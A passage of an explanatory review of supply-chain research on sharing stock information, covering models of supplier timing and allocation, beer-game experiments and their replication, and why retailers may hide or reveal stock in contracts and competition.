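Campbell also could not predict promotions from stock data. On the first day of a promotion, a retailer's distribution centre often shipped more than five times its recent daily average. If retailers had not announced their promotions, Campbell would have had to keep 70 days of average demand in the distribution centres to cover 99% of promotion demand.

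### A supplier with limited capacity

In Cachon and Fisher's model, the supplier can buy any amount at any time. A factory with limited capacity has to start work early, so advance warning of orders should be more useful to it. *Value of Information in Capacitated Supply Chains* (Gavirneni, Kapuscinski and Tayur, 1999) studies one such factory with a single retailer. The retailer orders nothing until its stock falls below a lower limit, then orders enough to reach an upper limit.

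Suppose the limits are 15 and 40, and the factory can make 10 units a day. If the retailer has sold 24 units since its last order, it has 16 left. Two more sales will trigger an order for at least 26 units, which is almost three days' work, so the factory should already be producing. If the retailer has sold only 5 units, the factory can wait and save the holding cost.

Gavirneni and colleagues compare three levels of knowledge a factory can have about a retailer. At the lowest, the factory knows only its past orders and treats each period's order as independent of the one before. At the middle, it knows the retailer's limits, the distribution of customer demand and the time since the last order. At the highest, it also knows how much the retailer has sold since then, and so how much stock is left. Moving from the lowest level to the middle cut the factory's costs by 10% to 90%, with an average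 of 50%. Moving from the middle to the highest cut them by a further 1% to 35%.

These percentages leave out the retailer's costs, so they are not comparable with Cachon and Fisher's. The 50% is also a poor measure of what sharing is worth, because the factory at the lowest level ignores what it could learn from its own records. They could show that a retailer that has just placed a large order is unlikely to place another the next day, much as a manufacturer can infer demand from past orders. The stock data themselves contribute the 1% to 35%.

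Gavirneni and colleagues found that the savings from sharing stock data rose with the factory's capacity. A factory that must run at full capacity every day to keep up will do so whatever it knows about the retailer's stock, so it needs some slack before it can use the data to choose when to produce.

### Ordering before the retailer does

*A Multi-Echelon Inventory System with Information Exchange* (Moinzadeh, 2000) studies only the timing of the supplier's orders. The supplier serves several identical retailers and fills their orders in the order they arrive, regardless of need. Each retailer orders one batch when its inventory position falls to its reorder point. The supplier orders a batch for itself when a retailer's position falls to *s* units above that point.

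Suppose a shop sells one unit a day and reorders when its position reaches 5. The supplier keeps no stock, and its own orders take five days to arrive. If it orders only when the shop does, the shop's batch leaves the supplier five days later. With *s* = 3, the supplier orders when the shop's position reaches 8. The shop orders three days later, and its batch leaves two days after that. A larger *s* shortens the wait but increases the risk that the batch arrives early and the supplier has to store it.

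Moinzadeh tested 600 combinations of settings and chose the best *s* for each. Without stock data (*s* = 0), the chain's costs were about 3.2% higher on average and 34.9% higher at most. Cachon and Fisher express savings as a share of the cost without data, and by that measure Moinzadeh's largest saving is 26%.

The average is again small, but Moinzadeh's results show where the larger gains are:

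- The supplier waits a long time for its own goods compared with the time it takes to reach the retailers. Most of the chain's safety stock then sits with the supplier, which is where better timing can reduce it.
- There are few retailers. With many, busy and quiet shops balance out, and some shop will soon need any batch that the supplier buys. With 16 retailers and low demand, the gain was zero.
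- Batches are of middling size. Small batches mean frequent orders, which keep the supplier up to date anyway. Very large ones leave so much stock in the chain that the safety stock hardly matters.
- Storage costs the supplier moderately less than it costs the retailers. If it costs the supplier almost nothing, it can simply keep plenty. If it costs both the same, most of the stock will be at the retailers.

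In a chain where each stage has a single customer, Fangruo Chen found that giving every stage the final demand data and basing its orders on all the stock downstream saved 1.75% on average and 9% at most. The saving grew with the number of stages, the lead times and the batch sizes, but shrank as demand became more variable. Cachon and Fisher expect sharing to be much more valuable for fashion, toys and other short-lived products, whose average demand nobody knows in advance. Their model does not cover these products because its supplier knows the average from the start.

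Better allocation alone seems to save about as little on average as better timing. Axsäter (2007), in *On the First Come-First Served Rule in Multi-Echelon Inventory Control*, proved that when there are very many retailers, serving them in the order they ask can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule. But in the paper's numerical tests, a better rule reduced costs by only about 2% on average.

Stock figures are useful mainly at certain moments, so retailers may not need to send them all the time. *Coordinated Communication and Inventory Optimization in Multi-Retailer Supply Chains* (Sudhakara and Zhang, 2025) studies retailers that choose when to share data with one another, at a cost for each message. Sharing limited summaries was often enough to get the best possible results, and choosing when to share worked better than always or never sharing.

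### Honest figures and obedient firms

All these models assume that the stock figures are true and that every firm follows its assigned rule. Allocation by need depends especially heavily on these assumptions. In the example, the supplier sends the only batch to B because B has 10 units and A has 20. In practice, A cannot be sure of selling only 10 units a week, and would like the batch in case it sells more. If A reports 5 units instead of 20, it gets the batch, and B ends up owing its customers 10 units. The orders-only rule has a similar weakness, because a shop can move up the queue by ordering two batches when it needs one.

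Even with honest figures, allocation by need can cost some retailers more than it saves them. A shop that keeps a careful reserve has to wait for stock whenever a less careful one runs low, and it risks running out itself if the week is busy. If the two shops compete, it also loses the customers it would have gained when its rival ran out. The planner's total doesn't show this because one shop's losses are offset by the other's savings.

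Aviv and Federgruen (1998), whose work Chen summarises, model a supplier and retailers that each minimise their own costs, which is closer to real conditions. When the supplier could see retail sales as they happened, total costs fell by about 2% on average, and most of the saving went to the supplier. When the supplier also decided what to ship to each retailer, costs fell by another 4.7%. This further saving assumes a contract that gives the supplier a reason to minimise everyone's costs, not just its own. Moinzadeh leaves to later work how to give separate firms a reason to act as the planner would want. The models also leave out prices, and so the risk that a supplier will use stock data to charge a retailer more.

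## People who can see everyone's stock

The models of a supplier with several retailers assume that every firm follows its assigned ordering rule. The players in Sterman's beer game ordered far more erratically than a good rule would, but they did not know the pattern of customer demand, so some of the variation in their orders might have been sensible forecasting. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed that possibility by telling every player the pattern, then ran the game again with everyone able to see the stock at every stage.

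### Known demand, hidden stock

Forty-four business undergraduates at the University of Minnesota played in 11 teams of four. Each student sat at a separate computer, and they were told not to talk. Starting stock and costs were the usual ones for the game. Each week, customer demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, regardless of earlier weeks. The researchers explained this and left it written on the board. The game ran for 48 weeks, but the players did not know when it would end. Each earned $5 plus up to $20, depending on how their team's total cost compared with the other teams'.

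Under these conditions a base-stock policy with a fixed target is best, so orders should vary only as much as customer demand, which has a variance of about 6.7. Order variance actually averaged 10.7 for retailers and 58 for factories, a bullwhip ratio of almost nine at the factory. Variance rose at 27 of the 33 links between neighbouring stages.

Croson and Donohue estimated how each player's orders responded to stock. Someone who follows a base-stock policy orders one case fewer for every extra case on the shelf or on order. The average player ordered 0.24 fewer cases for each extra case on the shelf and 0.03 fewer for each extra case on order, and all 44 players gave less weight to goods on order than to goods on the shelf.

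Fifteen of 16 experienced logistics managers made the same mistake in an informal, unpaid version, even though many of them already knew the game. Their orders swung less than the students' did. The researchers discarded a fifth team of managers, which had the worst results, because its distributor and factory had colluded.

### Every stage's stock on the screen

Another 44 students played on the same day with the same rules and weekly demands. Their screens also showed a four-bar chart of each stage's on-hand stock minus its backorders. The chart did not include goods on order.

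| Stage | Order variance, stock hidden | Order variance, stock shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | −6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | −9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | −52% |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | −37% |

Almost all of the improvement came at the distributor and the factory. The changes at the retailer and the wholesaler were small enough to be due to chance. The bullwhip effect remained. Factory orders still varied more than five times as much as customer demand, and variance rose at 23 of the 33 links.

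The chart did not correct the players' mistake. Each case on order again counted as about 0.03 of a case, and 42 of the 44 players gave goods on order too little weight. Croson and Donohue suggest that the chart instead helped upstream players interpret the orders they received. Suppose a distributor who usually ships 4 cases gets an order for 15. Without the chart, it looks like a jump in demand. With the chart, the distributor may see that the wholesaler owes 10 cases while the retailer has plenty, and conclude that the wholesaler is catching up and will soon order less.

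*The impact of information visibility on ordering dynamics in a supply chain* (Gonçalves and Moshtari, 2021) qualifies this account by pooling the data with those from an earlier experiment, in which Croson and Donohue shared customer demand instead of stock. Players with the extra information reacted less strongly to changes in their own stock and paid more attention to goods on order, especially upstream. Croson and Donohue compared the two groups' average weights and found no significant difference, so any improvement in counting goods on order was probably slight.

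### Upstream or downstream stock

The distributor and the factory gained most, and the chart let them see stock close to the customer, which the retailer already could. Croson and Donohue suspected that this view was the valuable part. They tested the idea in 2003 with 96 MBA students and reported the results in *Upstream versus downstream information and its impact on the bullwhip effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2005). In some teams, players saw only their own stock. In others, each player also saw the stock of every stage upstream, and in the rest, the stock of every stage downstream. The table gives the average variance of orders.

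| Stage | Own stock only (7 teams) | Upstream stock added (9 teams) | Downstream stock added (8 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.2 | 11.5 | 9.4 |
| Wholesaler | 43.4 | 59.3 | 21.4 |
| Distributor | 87.4 | 56.2 | 32.3 |
| Factory | 181.7 | 93.4 | 57.3 |
| All stages | 80.7 | 55.1 | 30.1 |

Sharing information about downstream stock cut the average variance by 63%. Sharing information about upstream stock cut it by 32%, which could be due to chance, and the retailers and wholesalers who received that information ordered a little more erratically than those who didn't.

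A supplier that sees downstream stock can use changes in the retailer's stock to work out what customers bought, and can base its orders on all the stock between itself and the customer. A retailer can do much less with upstream figures. Even if it sees that its supplier has run out, it has nowhere else to buy, and ordering less would only leave it shorter later. Some players said afterwards that they were frustrated at watching their suppliers make what they considered poor decisions, and that they did not want to cut their own orders in response.

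A factory that reveals its stock to a retailer is therefore sharing the less useful kind of information, at least in a game with one supplier and a fixed price. A retailer that could switch suppliers or wait for a discount would have more use for this information.

These averages are rough. When the game also showed players the stock upstream of them, the variance of the factory's orders fell by almost half, although the factory has nobody upstream and so saw nothing new. Steadier orders from the distributor may explain part of the fall, and chance may explain the rest. With stock hidden and nearly identical rules, factory orders had an average variance of 58 among the undergraduates in 2002 and 182 among the MBA students in 2003. The gap between these two groups is about as large as the biggest effect of any stock display.

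The upstream stages gain most from stock figures that the downstream stages hold, so the downstream stages may have little incentive to share them. Croson and Donohue ask how suppliers could persuade their customers to do so.

Players who could see everyone's stock also had no control over the other stages' orders. Some factory players saw too much stock further down the chain but felt powerless to do anything about it, and one asked to take over the other stages' ordering. Croson and Donohue suggest that information may be more valuable when the right to make decisions is transferred along with it. In June 2026, researchers at Kiel University registered a laboratory experiment on a related question, *Vertical Control in a Supply Chain and the Bullwhip Effect*.

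### The replication

In 2023, Davis, Flicker and colleagues published *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science*, which reports new tests of ten prominent experiments from that journal, each repeated at two sites. One was the 2006 comparison of hidden and displayed stock. In *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, Katok, Hyndman and colleagues report that 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas and 224 at the University of Wisconsin-Madison played the game. The researchers had aimed for a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, and Madison fell slightly short.

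| Sample | Mean variance, hidden | Mean variance, shown | Median, hidden | Median, shown | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 88 players | 33 | 22 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 0.056 |
| Dallas, 260 players | 8,434 | 4,347 | 20.5 | 17.6 | 0.221 |
| Madison, 224 players | 1,148 | 4,647 | 30.9 | 19.8 | 0.048 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The Madison result was below 0.05 and the Dallas result was not, so Katok and colleagues call this a partial replication. The original result was also borderline. Croson and Donohue reported a p-value of 0.028, which counts only differences in the expected direction. Counting both directions, as the replication did, gives 0.056.

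The means are huge because a few players placed enormous orders. A player who ordered 2,400 cases in one week and 4 in each of the others would have a variance of about 120,000, which would raise the average variance of a group of 112 by more than 1,000 but barely change the median. The p-values come from a test that ranks players by variance, so the most extreme player just gets the highest rank, no matter how large the order. Katok and colleagues also tried several ways of removing the extreme players, and none changed the conclusion at either site.

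Croson and Donohue (2022) point out in *Response to Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* that some Dallas students played from home, while the Madison and Minnesota students sat together in classrooms. Being in one room may reassure players that their partners understand the game and are paying attention. Croson and Donohue add that larger samples are more likely to include people with unusual strategies, and that today's students have learned about the bullwhip effect in class. The last suggestion fits the data poorly, because the typical player with hidden stock was no steadier in the new samples than in 2002.

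The display lowered the median variance in all three samples, by 14% in Dallas, 24% in the original and 36% in Madison. It probably steadies the typical player's orders, though how much is uncertain. It does not seem to prevent the rare cases of extreme variance, since the mean variance in Madison was four times as high with stock on display as with stock hidden.

The more specific findings deserve less confidence. The replication tested only the overall effect of the display, so the evidence for larger gains upstream and for the advantage of seeing downstream stock still comes from groups of seven to 11 teams. The tests also count each player separately, although the four teammates react to one another's orders, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *Improving Credibility of Scientific Findings Requires Reproducibility and Replicability* (2023), by the journal's editor, David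 Simchi-Levi, reports that six of the project's ten papers replicated at both sites, two (including this one) at one site, and two at neither.

### Forgotten orders or distrust of partners

One explanation for the swings that remain is that players neglect goods on order. Another is that they do not trust their partners to order sensibly. A retailer that fears the wholesaler will run out for no good reason wants some spare stock, and can get it only by ordering more than it sells. The wholesaler then sees a jump in orders and has the same worry about the distributor. *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (Croson, Donohue, Katok and Sterman, 2014) calls this uncertainty about partners "coordination risk".

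They tested it in a beer game where customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so there was no demand to forecast. All the players knew this and passed a quiz on it. Every stage began with no stock and 4 cases at each step of the delivery pipeline. If all four players kept ordering 4, the team would pay nothing.

No team came close. Even without the two most extreme teams, the median standard deviation of orders was 15.7 cases. Croson and colleagues report that in the most extreme team, the retailer never ordered more than 36 cases in a week, yet the wholesaler once ordered 30,000. About 72% of players ordered a number other than 4 before their incoming orders, deliveries or stock had changed, and most of these ordered more. One retailer kept a few cases "just in case something happened along the line".

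The researchers then changed one feature or more in three further versions, each with 40 new players:

- When they publicly explained the best ordering rule to all four players, the median standard deviation fell to 5.4.
- When they also replaced three of the four players with programs that followed the rule, and told the remaining player so, it fell to 1.7. The fair comparison is with retailers in the original version, who also received constant orders, and whose figure was 3.9.
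- When they explained no rule but gave every stage 12 cases at the start, it fell to 3.8. The median team cost dropped from $9,151 to $1,890, although the extra stock cost money to hold.

In every version, the typical player counted less than a quarter of the goods on order, and the differences between versions could be due to chance. Players may have reacted more strongly to shortages in the original version, where the median player tried to close 47% of any gap in stock each week, compared with 24% to 28% in the others. Croson and colleagues compare this to driving, where someone close behind an unpredictable car has to brake hard, while someone farther back can ease off the accelerator.

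These drops are weaker evidence of distrust than they seem, because explaining the rule taught players what to do as well as what to expect from their partners. Comparing human with programmed partners isolates trust better, since both groups of players had heard the same explanation. Retailers with human partners had a median standard deviation of 2.5, against 1.7 for people with programmed partners, and a difference of that size could be chance. Even with programmed partners, 69% of players departed from 4 unprovoked. Neglect of goods on order cannot fully explain the swings either, since they fell by two-thirds after the public explanation while the neglect stayed the same. Distrust may prompt an unnecessary order, which neglect then turns into a long swing.

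The explanations differ on what sharing stock information should achieve. If players neglect what they have on order, showing them other stages' stock does not correct this, because they already know what they have on order and fail to use it. Sharing then helps mainly the upstream stages, which can recognise that their customers' orders are erratic. This matches the 2006 results. A program that counts every case on order would help more than a chart, though *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) notes that language models playing the game also undercount these cases.

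If the problem is distrust, sharing stock information should help when it makes partners more predictable. The 2005 experiment found no sign that seeing upstream stock steadied downstream orders, although a retailer that sees a well-stocked supplier has less reason to hoard. A stock figure shows what a partner has now, not what it will order next, and a nervous retailer may order more when it sees that its supplier has run out. If distrust is the cause, stages would gain more from announcing their ordering rules, or from each keeping a dozen spare cases, than from seeing one another's stock.

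## A retailer that hides its stock from its supplier

The students in the beer game shared their team's total cost, so none of them had a reason to hide stock from a teammate. A retailer and a supplier that are separate firms may have such a reason. Even when neither hides anything, their separate goals lead them away from the stock levels that would minimize their combined cost, and *Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Policies in a Two-Stage Supply Chain* (Cachon and Zipkin, 1999) calculates how far.

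### Two firms, two stock targets

In their model, a supplier sells to one retailer that faces random demand and backorders what it cannot fill. Both firms follow base-stock policies and choose their stock targets once, simultaneously. Each firm pays to hold its own stock. A backorder at the retailer costs the retailer money and may also cost the supplier, whose product the customer wanted.

The supplier's share of the stockout cost matters because the retailer ignores it. In the earlier example, the shop's best target was about 37 units, with a holding cost of $1 and a stockout cost of $9. Assume for now that the supplier always delivers on time. If a backorder costs the two firms $9 in total, 37 is also the best target for the pair. If the supplier bears half of the $9, the shop weighs its $1 holding cost against only $4.50 and sets a target of about 35. If the shop bears only $1, its target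 falls to 30 and it runs out half the time.

The supplier has two opposing biases. Ignoring what the retailer saves when deliveries are reliable leads it to hold too little stock, while ignoring the cost of the stock that its reliable deliveries put on the retailer's shelf leads it to hold too much. A supplier that bears none of the stockout cost has no reason to hold any stock.

Cachon and Zipkin looked for the equilibrium, the pair of targets at which neither firm can lower its own cost by changing its target alone. In one version of their game, each firm tracks only its local stock, while in the other, each tracks all the stock from its own stage downstream, so the supplier's target covers the whole chain. Both versions nearly always have a single equilibrium, which differs from the cheapest solution for the chain.

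The two equilibria also differ because the way the supplier counts stock changes what the retailer gains by raising its target. Suppose the retailer's target is 35 and the supplier keeps 25 units of its own. If the supplier tracks local stock and the retailer raises its target to 40, the supplier still keeps 25, so the chain holds 65 and the retailer is better protected against late deliveries. If the supplier instead keeps 60 units in the whole chain, the same change reduces its own reserve to 20. Whenever the supplier runs short, the retailer ends up with the same stock as before. The retailer therefore gains nothing from raising its target, and picks the one that would suit it if deliveries were always on time.

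Separate decisions often add little to the chain's costs. When the firms bore equal shares of the stockout cost, the chain's costs were typically 5% above the minimum, and no more than 8% above it in 95% of cases. Much larger gaps, some above 40%, appeared when one firm bore at least nine times as much as the other. A retailer that bears little of the stockout cost keeps little stock. The supplier cannot reach customers directly, so it may hold so much that the chain has more stock than it needs.

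Simple payments between the firms can remove the gap. Suppose they agree that the shop should bear half of all retail-level costs, or $0.50 for each unit held and $4.50 for each backorder. If they already split the stockout cost equally, the supplier only has to pay half of the shop's holding cost. If the shop bears just $1 of the $9 stockout cost, the supplier pays it $0.50 per unit in stock, and the shop pays the supplier $3.50 per backorder. In both cases the shop's best target returns to 37. When the supplier can also run short, a third payment for each unit it delivers late gives it a reason to hold the right amount of stock.

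Researchers have since trained software agents to act as a factory and a retailer, penalizing each for the other's stockouts, which serves a similar purpose. When the payments are between firms, both can count the supplier's late deliveries, but the supplier needs a way to verify the retailer's stock and backorders, because a retailer paid for every unit it holds has an incentive to overstate its stock. Using payments to align the firms' goals therefore depends on the retailer's willingness to share its records.

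### What a full shelf is worth in a negotiation

In Cachon and Zipkin's game, the targets are fixed and no one renegotiates the price of the goods. A supplier that can set new terms each time could judge from the retailer's stock how badly the retailer needs a delivery. *Dynamic Supplier Contracts Under Asymmetric Inventory Information* (Zhang, Nagarajan and Sošić, 2010) studies a supplier that cannot see that stock. At the start of each period, the supplier offers the retailer a contract. The retailer buys before it knows demand, loses the sales it cannot fill, and carries any leftover stock into the next period. The supplier sees neither the sales nor the leftovers, so it designs each new contract from what it believes the retailer has left.

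Zhang and colleagues say that this describes retailers who distort their past sales to get better terms. In a simple one-week version, a shop sells a product for $10, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. The shop cannot sell any units left at the end of that week. The first unit is almost certain to sell, so it is worth about $10 to the shop, while the 20th is worth $8 and the 60th $4. The supplier can make a unit for $4, so the two firms together earn most if the shop starts the week with 60 units. The shop is equally likely to have 0 or 20 units left from the previous week.

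A supplier that sees an empty shelf offers 60 units for $420, their full value to the shop. If it sees 20 units on the shelf, it offers 40 more for $240, again their full value. The shop gains nothing from the purchase in either case.

Now suppose that the shop hides its stock and the supplier puts both offers on the table. The empty shop will claim to have 20 units and take the smaller package. Forty units are worth $320 to a shop with nothing on its shelf, so it gains $80. To prevent this, the supplier has to make the larger package cheaper or the smaller one less attractive. The best menu does both:

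| | Shop with 0 left | Shop with 20 left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock visible: offer | 60 units for $420 | 40 units for $240 | |
| Shop's gain | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Supplier's profit | $180 | $80 | $130 |
| Stock hidden: offer | 60 units for $380 | 20 units for $140 | |
| Shop's gain | $40 | $0 | $20 |
| Supplier's profit | $140 | $60 | $100 |

Economists call this screening. The supplier offers a menu on which each kind of shop does best by choosing the package meant for it, so the choice reveals the stock level. The empty shop still gets 60 units, but pays $40 less than they are worth to it. The shop with 20 left gets only 20 of the 40 units it ought to have. The supplier cuts that package because each unit in it is worth $2 more to the empty shop than to the stocked one, so an empty shop would gain $2 per unit by pretending to have stock. The 40th unit earns the supplier nothing,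 so leaving it out simply saves $2 whenever the shop is empty. The supplier keeps cutting until the profit it loses on the next unit also reaches $2, which happens at 20 units.

Hiding its stock raises the shop's profit by an average of $20 a week and lowers the supplier's by $30. Their combined profit falls by $10 because the stocked shop starts the week with 40 units instead of 60 and turns away customers it could have served at a profit.

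### Cutoffs and single batches

If the leftover stock can take many values, the supplier sells less to shops with more stock and, beyond some level, nothing. Suppose the shop in the example has x units left, with x equally likely to be any number from 0 to 40. A supplier that could see the stock would sell the shop 60 − x units. A supplier that cannot see it does best to sell 60 − 2x, so a shop with 30 or more units left buys nothing, although it would have bought between 20 and 30 units from a supplier that could see its stock.

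With two stock levels, the menu can shrink to one item. If production costs $6 a unit instead of $4, the supplier's best offer is a single package of 40 units for $320. The empty shop buys it and gains nothing. The shop with 20 left refuses, even though another 20 units would have been worth $140 to it and cost $120 to make. The supplier would earn so little from stocked shops that it does better to give up those sales and avoid the discount it would need to offer empty shops to be honest about their stock.

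Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result for their many-period model. When production and holding costs are relatively high, the best contract can be a batch-order contract, which minimises the retailer's advantage from hidden stock. *A Stationary Infinite-Horizon Supply Contract Under Asymmetric Inventory Information*, a later paper on long-term contracts, describes it as a fixed quantity for a fixed payment, for a retailer with no stock.

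The problem is harder when trade repeats than in the one-week example, because what the retailer buys today affects what it has left tomorrow, and therefore the terms it can expect. A batch-order contract keeps this manageable. The retailer takes the batch only when its shelf is empty, so the supplier knows exactly how much stock the retailer starts the week with. Once customers arrive, the supplier is again uncertain how much is left.

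The one-week example gives the supplier all the bargaining power, since the shop can only accept or reject a package. *Designing Multi-Period Supply Contracts in a Two-Echelon Supply Chain with Asymmetric Information* (Mobini, van den Heuvel and Wagelmans, 2014) models a retailer that can reject the whole menu and impose its own ordering plan. The supplier then has to attach a payment to each plan it would prefer.

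A retailer may also want its supplier to see that it has plenty of stock. Suppose a supplier with no production costs charges a price per unit, and a retailer can sell q units at a price of 100 − q dollars each. The supplier's best price is $50 if the retailer has nothing left over, but $40 if it has 10 units, because a retailer with stock buys less at any price. The retailer can therefore buy extra units in one period to get a lower price in the next, but only if the supplier knows about them. *The Implications of Visibility on the Use of Strategic Inventory* (2019) finds that, if there is no uncertainty to respond to, the supplier may prefer not to see the retailer's stock. Whether the retailer is willing to show its stock depends on the cost of holding it.

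### The supplier's price and the retailer's rivals

A retailer that shares its stock levels with its supplier in effect shares its sales too, and sales reveal demand. In *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition*, Li (2002) identifies two ways a retailer loses when its supplier learns about demand.

The first is the supplier's price. Suppose the market is strong in half of all weeks, when a shop can sell q units at 120 − q dollars each, and weak in the other half, when the price is 80 − q. Only the shop knows which kind of week it is. The supplier, again with no production costs, charges $50 a unit every week. The shop buys 35 units in a strong week and 15 in a weak one, earning $1,225 and $225, an average of $725. If the shop shares what it knows, the supplier charges $60 in strong weeks and $40 in weak ones. The shop then earns $900 and $400, an average of $650.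 It gains from sharing in weak weeks but loses more in strong ones, when it buys more.

The second is leakage, where the supplier passes the information to other retailers or they infer it from what the supplier does. In Li's model, retailers each have an imperfect estimate of demand and compete by choosing how much to sell. A retailer that doesn't share its estimate can use it along with whatever leaks from the others, while one that shares has only the information everyone has. Li finds that the manufacturer gains from every additional retailer that shares, that each retailer loses by sharing, and that in the end none of them shares.

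*Information Leakage in Supply Chains*, by Kong, Rajagopalan and Zhang, recounts the case of Newbury Comics, a small American chain known for spotting hit records early. The chain reported its sales to SoundScan, which passed them to the record labels, and the labels supported its promotions in return. The data also reached Handleman, a middleman that managed the shelves of Wal-Mart and other large stores and used the figures to decide what to stock. Newbury realised that it was losing its edge and stopped sharing.

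Leaked stock figures would not always hurt a retailer. Li finds that retailers usually gain when information about their costs leaks, because rivals hold back when they learn that a retailer's cost is low. High stock might have the same effect, since it suggests that demand is weak and that the retailer will want to sell the goods anyway. Empty shelves suggest strong demand and would attract rivals. A retailer would therefore want rivals to know about its stock when it has plenty but not when it has sold out.

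### When the order itself leaks

Even if a retailer shares no data, its supplier sees its orders and can tell a rival about them. *Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain* (Anand and Goyal, 2009) models an established retailer that knows whether demand is strong or weak and a newcomer that does not. The established retailer orders first. The supplier decides whether to reveal that order to the newcomer, which then places its own.

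A supplier that earns a fixed price per unit always reveals the order size to the newcomer. A large order signals strong demand and will persuade the newcomer to order more. If the supplier revealed only large orders, the newcomer would infer from silence that the order was small.

The established retailer knows this and changes what it orders. Suppose that, after paying for the goods, a retailer's profit per unit is $80 in a strong market and $40 in a weak one, minus $1 for every unit the two retailers sell in total. In a strong market the established retailer would order 40 and the newcomer 20, and the established retailer would earn $800. If it ordered 20, as it would in a weak market, the newcomer would conclude that demand was weak and order only 10, and the established retailer would earn $1,000. An order of 20 therefore can't show the newcomer that demand is weak. To convince the newcomer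 when the market really is weak, the established retailer has to cut its order to about 15, which is too few to be worth ordering in a strong market, even to mislead the newcomer. The smaller order reduces its profit by about $11 from the $200 it would otherwise earn.

When the strong market is at least three times the size of the weak one, the established retailer can order what it wants, because pretending that a strong market is weak would cost it too much. When the two are close in size, Anand and Goyal conclude that it orders the same amount in both, so its order reveals nothing. That result is in doubt because *Comment on "Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain"* finds errors in the analysis behind it and shows that such orders fail the standard test of reasonable beliefs, which Anand and Goyal said they passed. The comment is more positive about other tests.

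### What it takes to make a retailer share

A supplier can buy the data if it gains more from them than the retailer loses by sharing them. In the example with packages, seeing the retailer's stock raises the supplier's average profit by $30 and costs the retailer $20, so a weekly fee of $25 leaves both better off. In the example with a price per unit, the supplier gains $50 from learning about demand while the retailer loses $75, so no fee can leave both better off.

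The effect of sharing stock data depends on the contract. If the supplier sells packages, it uses the data to sell more to a well-stocked shop, which raises the two firms' total profit by $10. If it charges one price per unit, it uses the data to charge more in strong weeks and less in weak ones, which lowers the total by $25.

Competition between retailers makes a deal to share information easier, even with a price per unit. If four competing retailers all know demand exactly, they lose $48 in total when the supplier learns it too, while the supplier gains $80. A retailer earns less from knowledge that its rivals also have, so the supplier can buy that knowledge for less. For imperfect estimates, Li proves that the supplier can pay all retailers to share if the variance of their errors, divided by the variance of demand, is at most (n − 2)(n + 1)/2, where n is the number of retailers. This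 limit is five for four retailers, two for three and zero for two, so two retailers would need perfect estimates. Li also finds that consumers are worse off when all retailers share.

*On the Value of Demand Information Dissemination* (Hao, 2016) reports that the American chains CVS, Kmart and Wal-Mart began to pool sales data from their thousands of stores in 2001, and that major drug makers paid up to $25 million for the figures. Other retailers withhold their data because they suspect that suppliers would use it to "put one over us".

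The $25 fee works only if the shop agrees before it knows what it will have left. Once it knows, a shop with 20 units loses nothing by showing them and will do so for a token payment, so the supplier can conclude that a shop that refuses is empty. The stock figures must also be verifiable. Otherwise an empty shop could report 20 units, collect the fee and still gain $80 on the cheaper package.

A promise of confidentiality stops the supplier from passing data on, but rivals may still infer something from the price it charges them. Kong and colleagues describe a model by Li and Zhang (2008) in which this inference helps the retailers, who compete on price. They take a high wholesale price as a sign of strong demand and raise their own prices, which reduces sales, so the supplier keeps its price lower than it otherwise would. If competition is intense and the retailers' estimates are poor enough,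 all of them may share their data without payment.

Revenue sharing can give a supplier its own reason to keep a retailer's order secret. In a 2013 model, Kong and colleagues change Anand and Goyal's contract so that the supplier charges a lower wholesale price and takes a share of the retailers' revenue. The supplier then no longer wants to sell as many units as possible, because too many units push down the retail price. If it tells the newcomer about a large order, the two retailers may together order too much. When its share of revenue is moderate, the supplier prefers to say nothing across a wide range of wholesale prices, and the established retailer gains. Sometimes the newcomer gains too, since it can then order on equal terms with its rival instead of second.

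These models probably make secrecy look better than it is. Kong and colleagues note that research on leakage has focused on the harm a supplier can do with the data and left out the benefits of sharing, such as the better-timed production and deliveries that the earlier models measure. A retailer that needs scarce goods has more reason to share information. Eunji Lee's *Information Sharing and Coordination in Supply Chains* (2023) studies a retailer that knows demand and a supplier that knows its own capacity, each free to reveal or withhold its figure. The retailer reveals demand only when demand is above a certain level, and the supplier reveals capacity only when capacity is neither very low nor very high.

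## Stock reports that cannot be checked

In the example with packages, a shop that refuses to show its stock reveals that it is empty only if a well-stocked shop can prove what it has. Economists analyzed the cases with and without such proof in separate papers in the early 1980s.

### When the supplier can check

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who can withhold a fact but cannot misstate it. Suppose a shop has 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 units, each equally likely, and the supplier can count the stock of any shop that opens its storeroom. The shop wants the supplier to think it has as much stock as possible.

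If every shop kept its storeroom closed, the supplier would guess that each held 25 units, the average. Shops with 30, 40 or 50 units would then gain by opening theirs. Once they do, the supplier knows that a shop with a closed storeroom has 0, 10 or 20 units, and its guess falls to 10. The shop with 20 units now opens its storeroom, the guess falls to 5, and the shop with 10 units opens its storeroom too. Only the empty shop keeps its storeroom closed, and the supplier knows that it is empty. Economists call this unravelling. Disclosure is voluntary, but the supplier learns as much as it would if disclosure were compulsory. Shops with less than average stock would have preferred that no shop could open its storeroom.

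The cost of certification can stop the process partway. Suppose a certified count costs a shop as much as it gains when the supplier's guess of its stock rises by 12 units. The shops with 40 and 50 units still pay for one, and then so does the shop with 30. The shop with 20 units does not, because the certificate would raise the supplier's guess only from 10 to 20.

A shop with little stock can also hide that fact when the supplier is unsure whether the shop knows its own stock. If half of all shops have no reliable count, and the supplier cannot tell which, a shop with 0 or 10 units can keep its storeroom closed and pass for one of them. The supplier then guesses that the shop holds 20 units.

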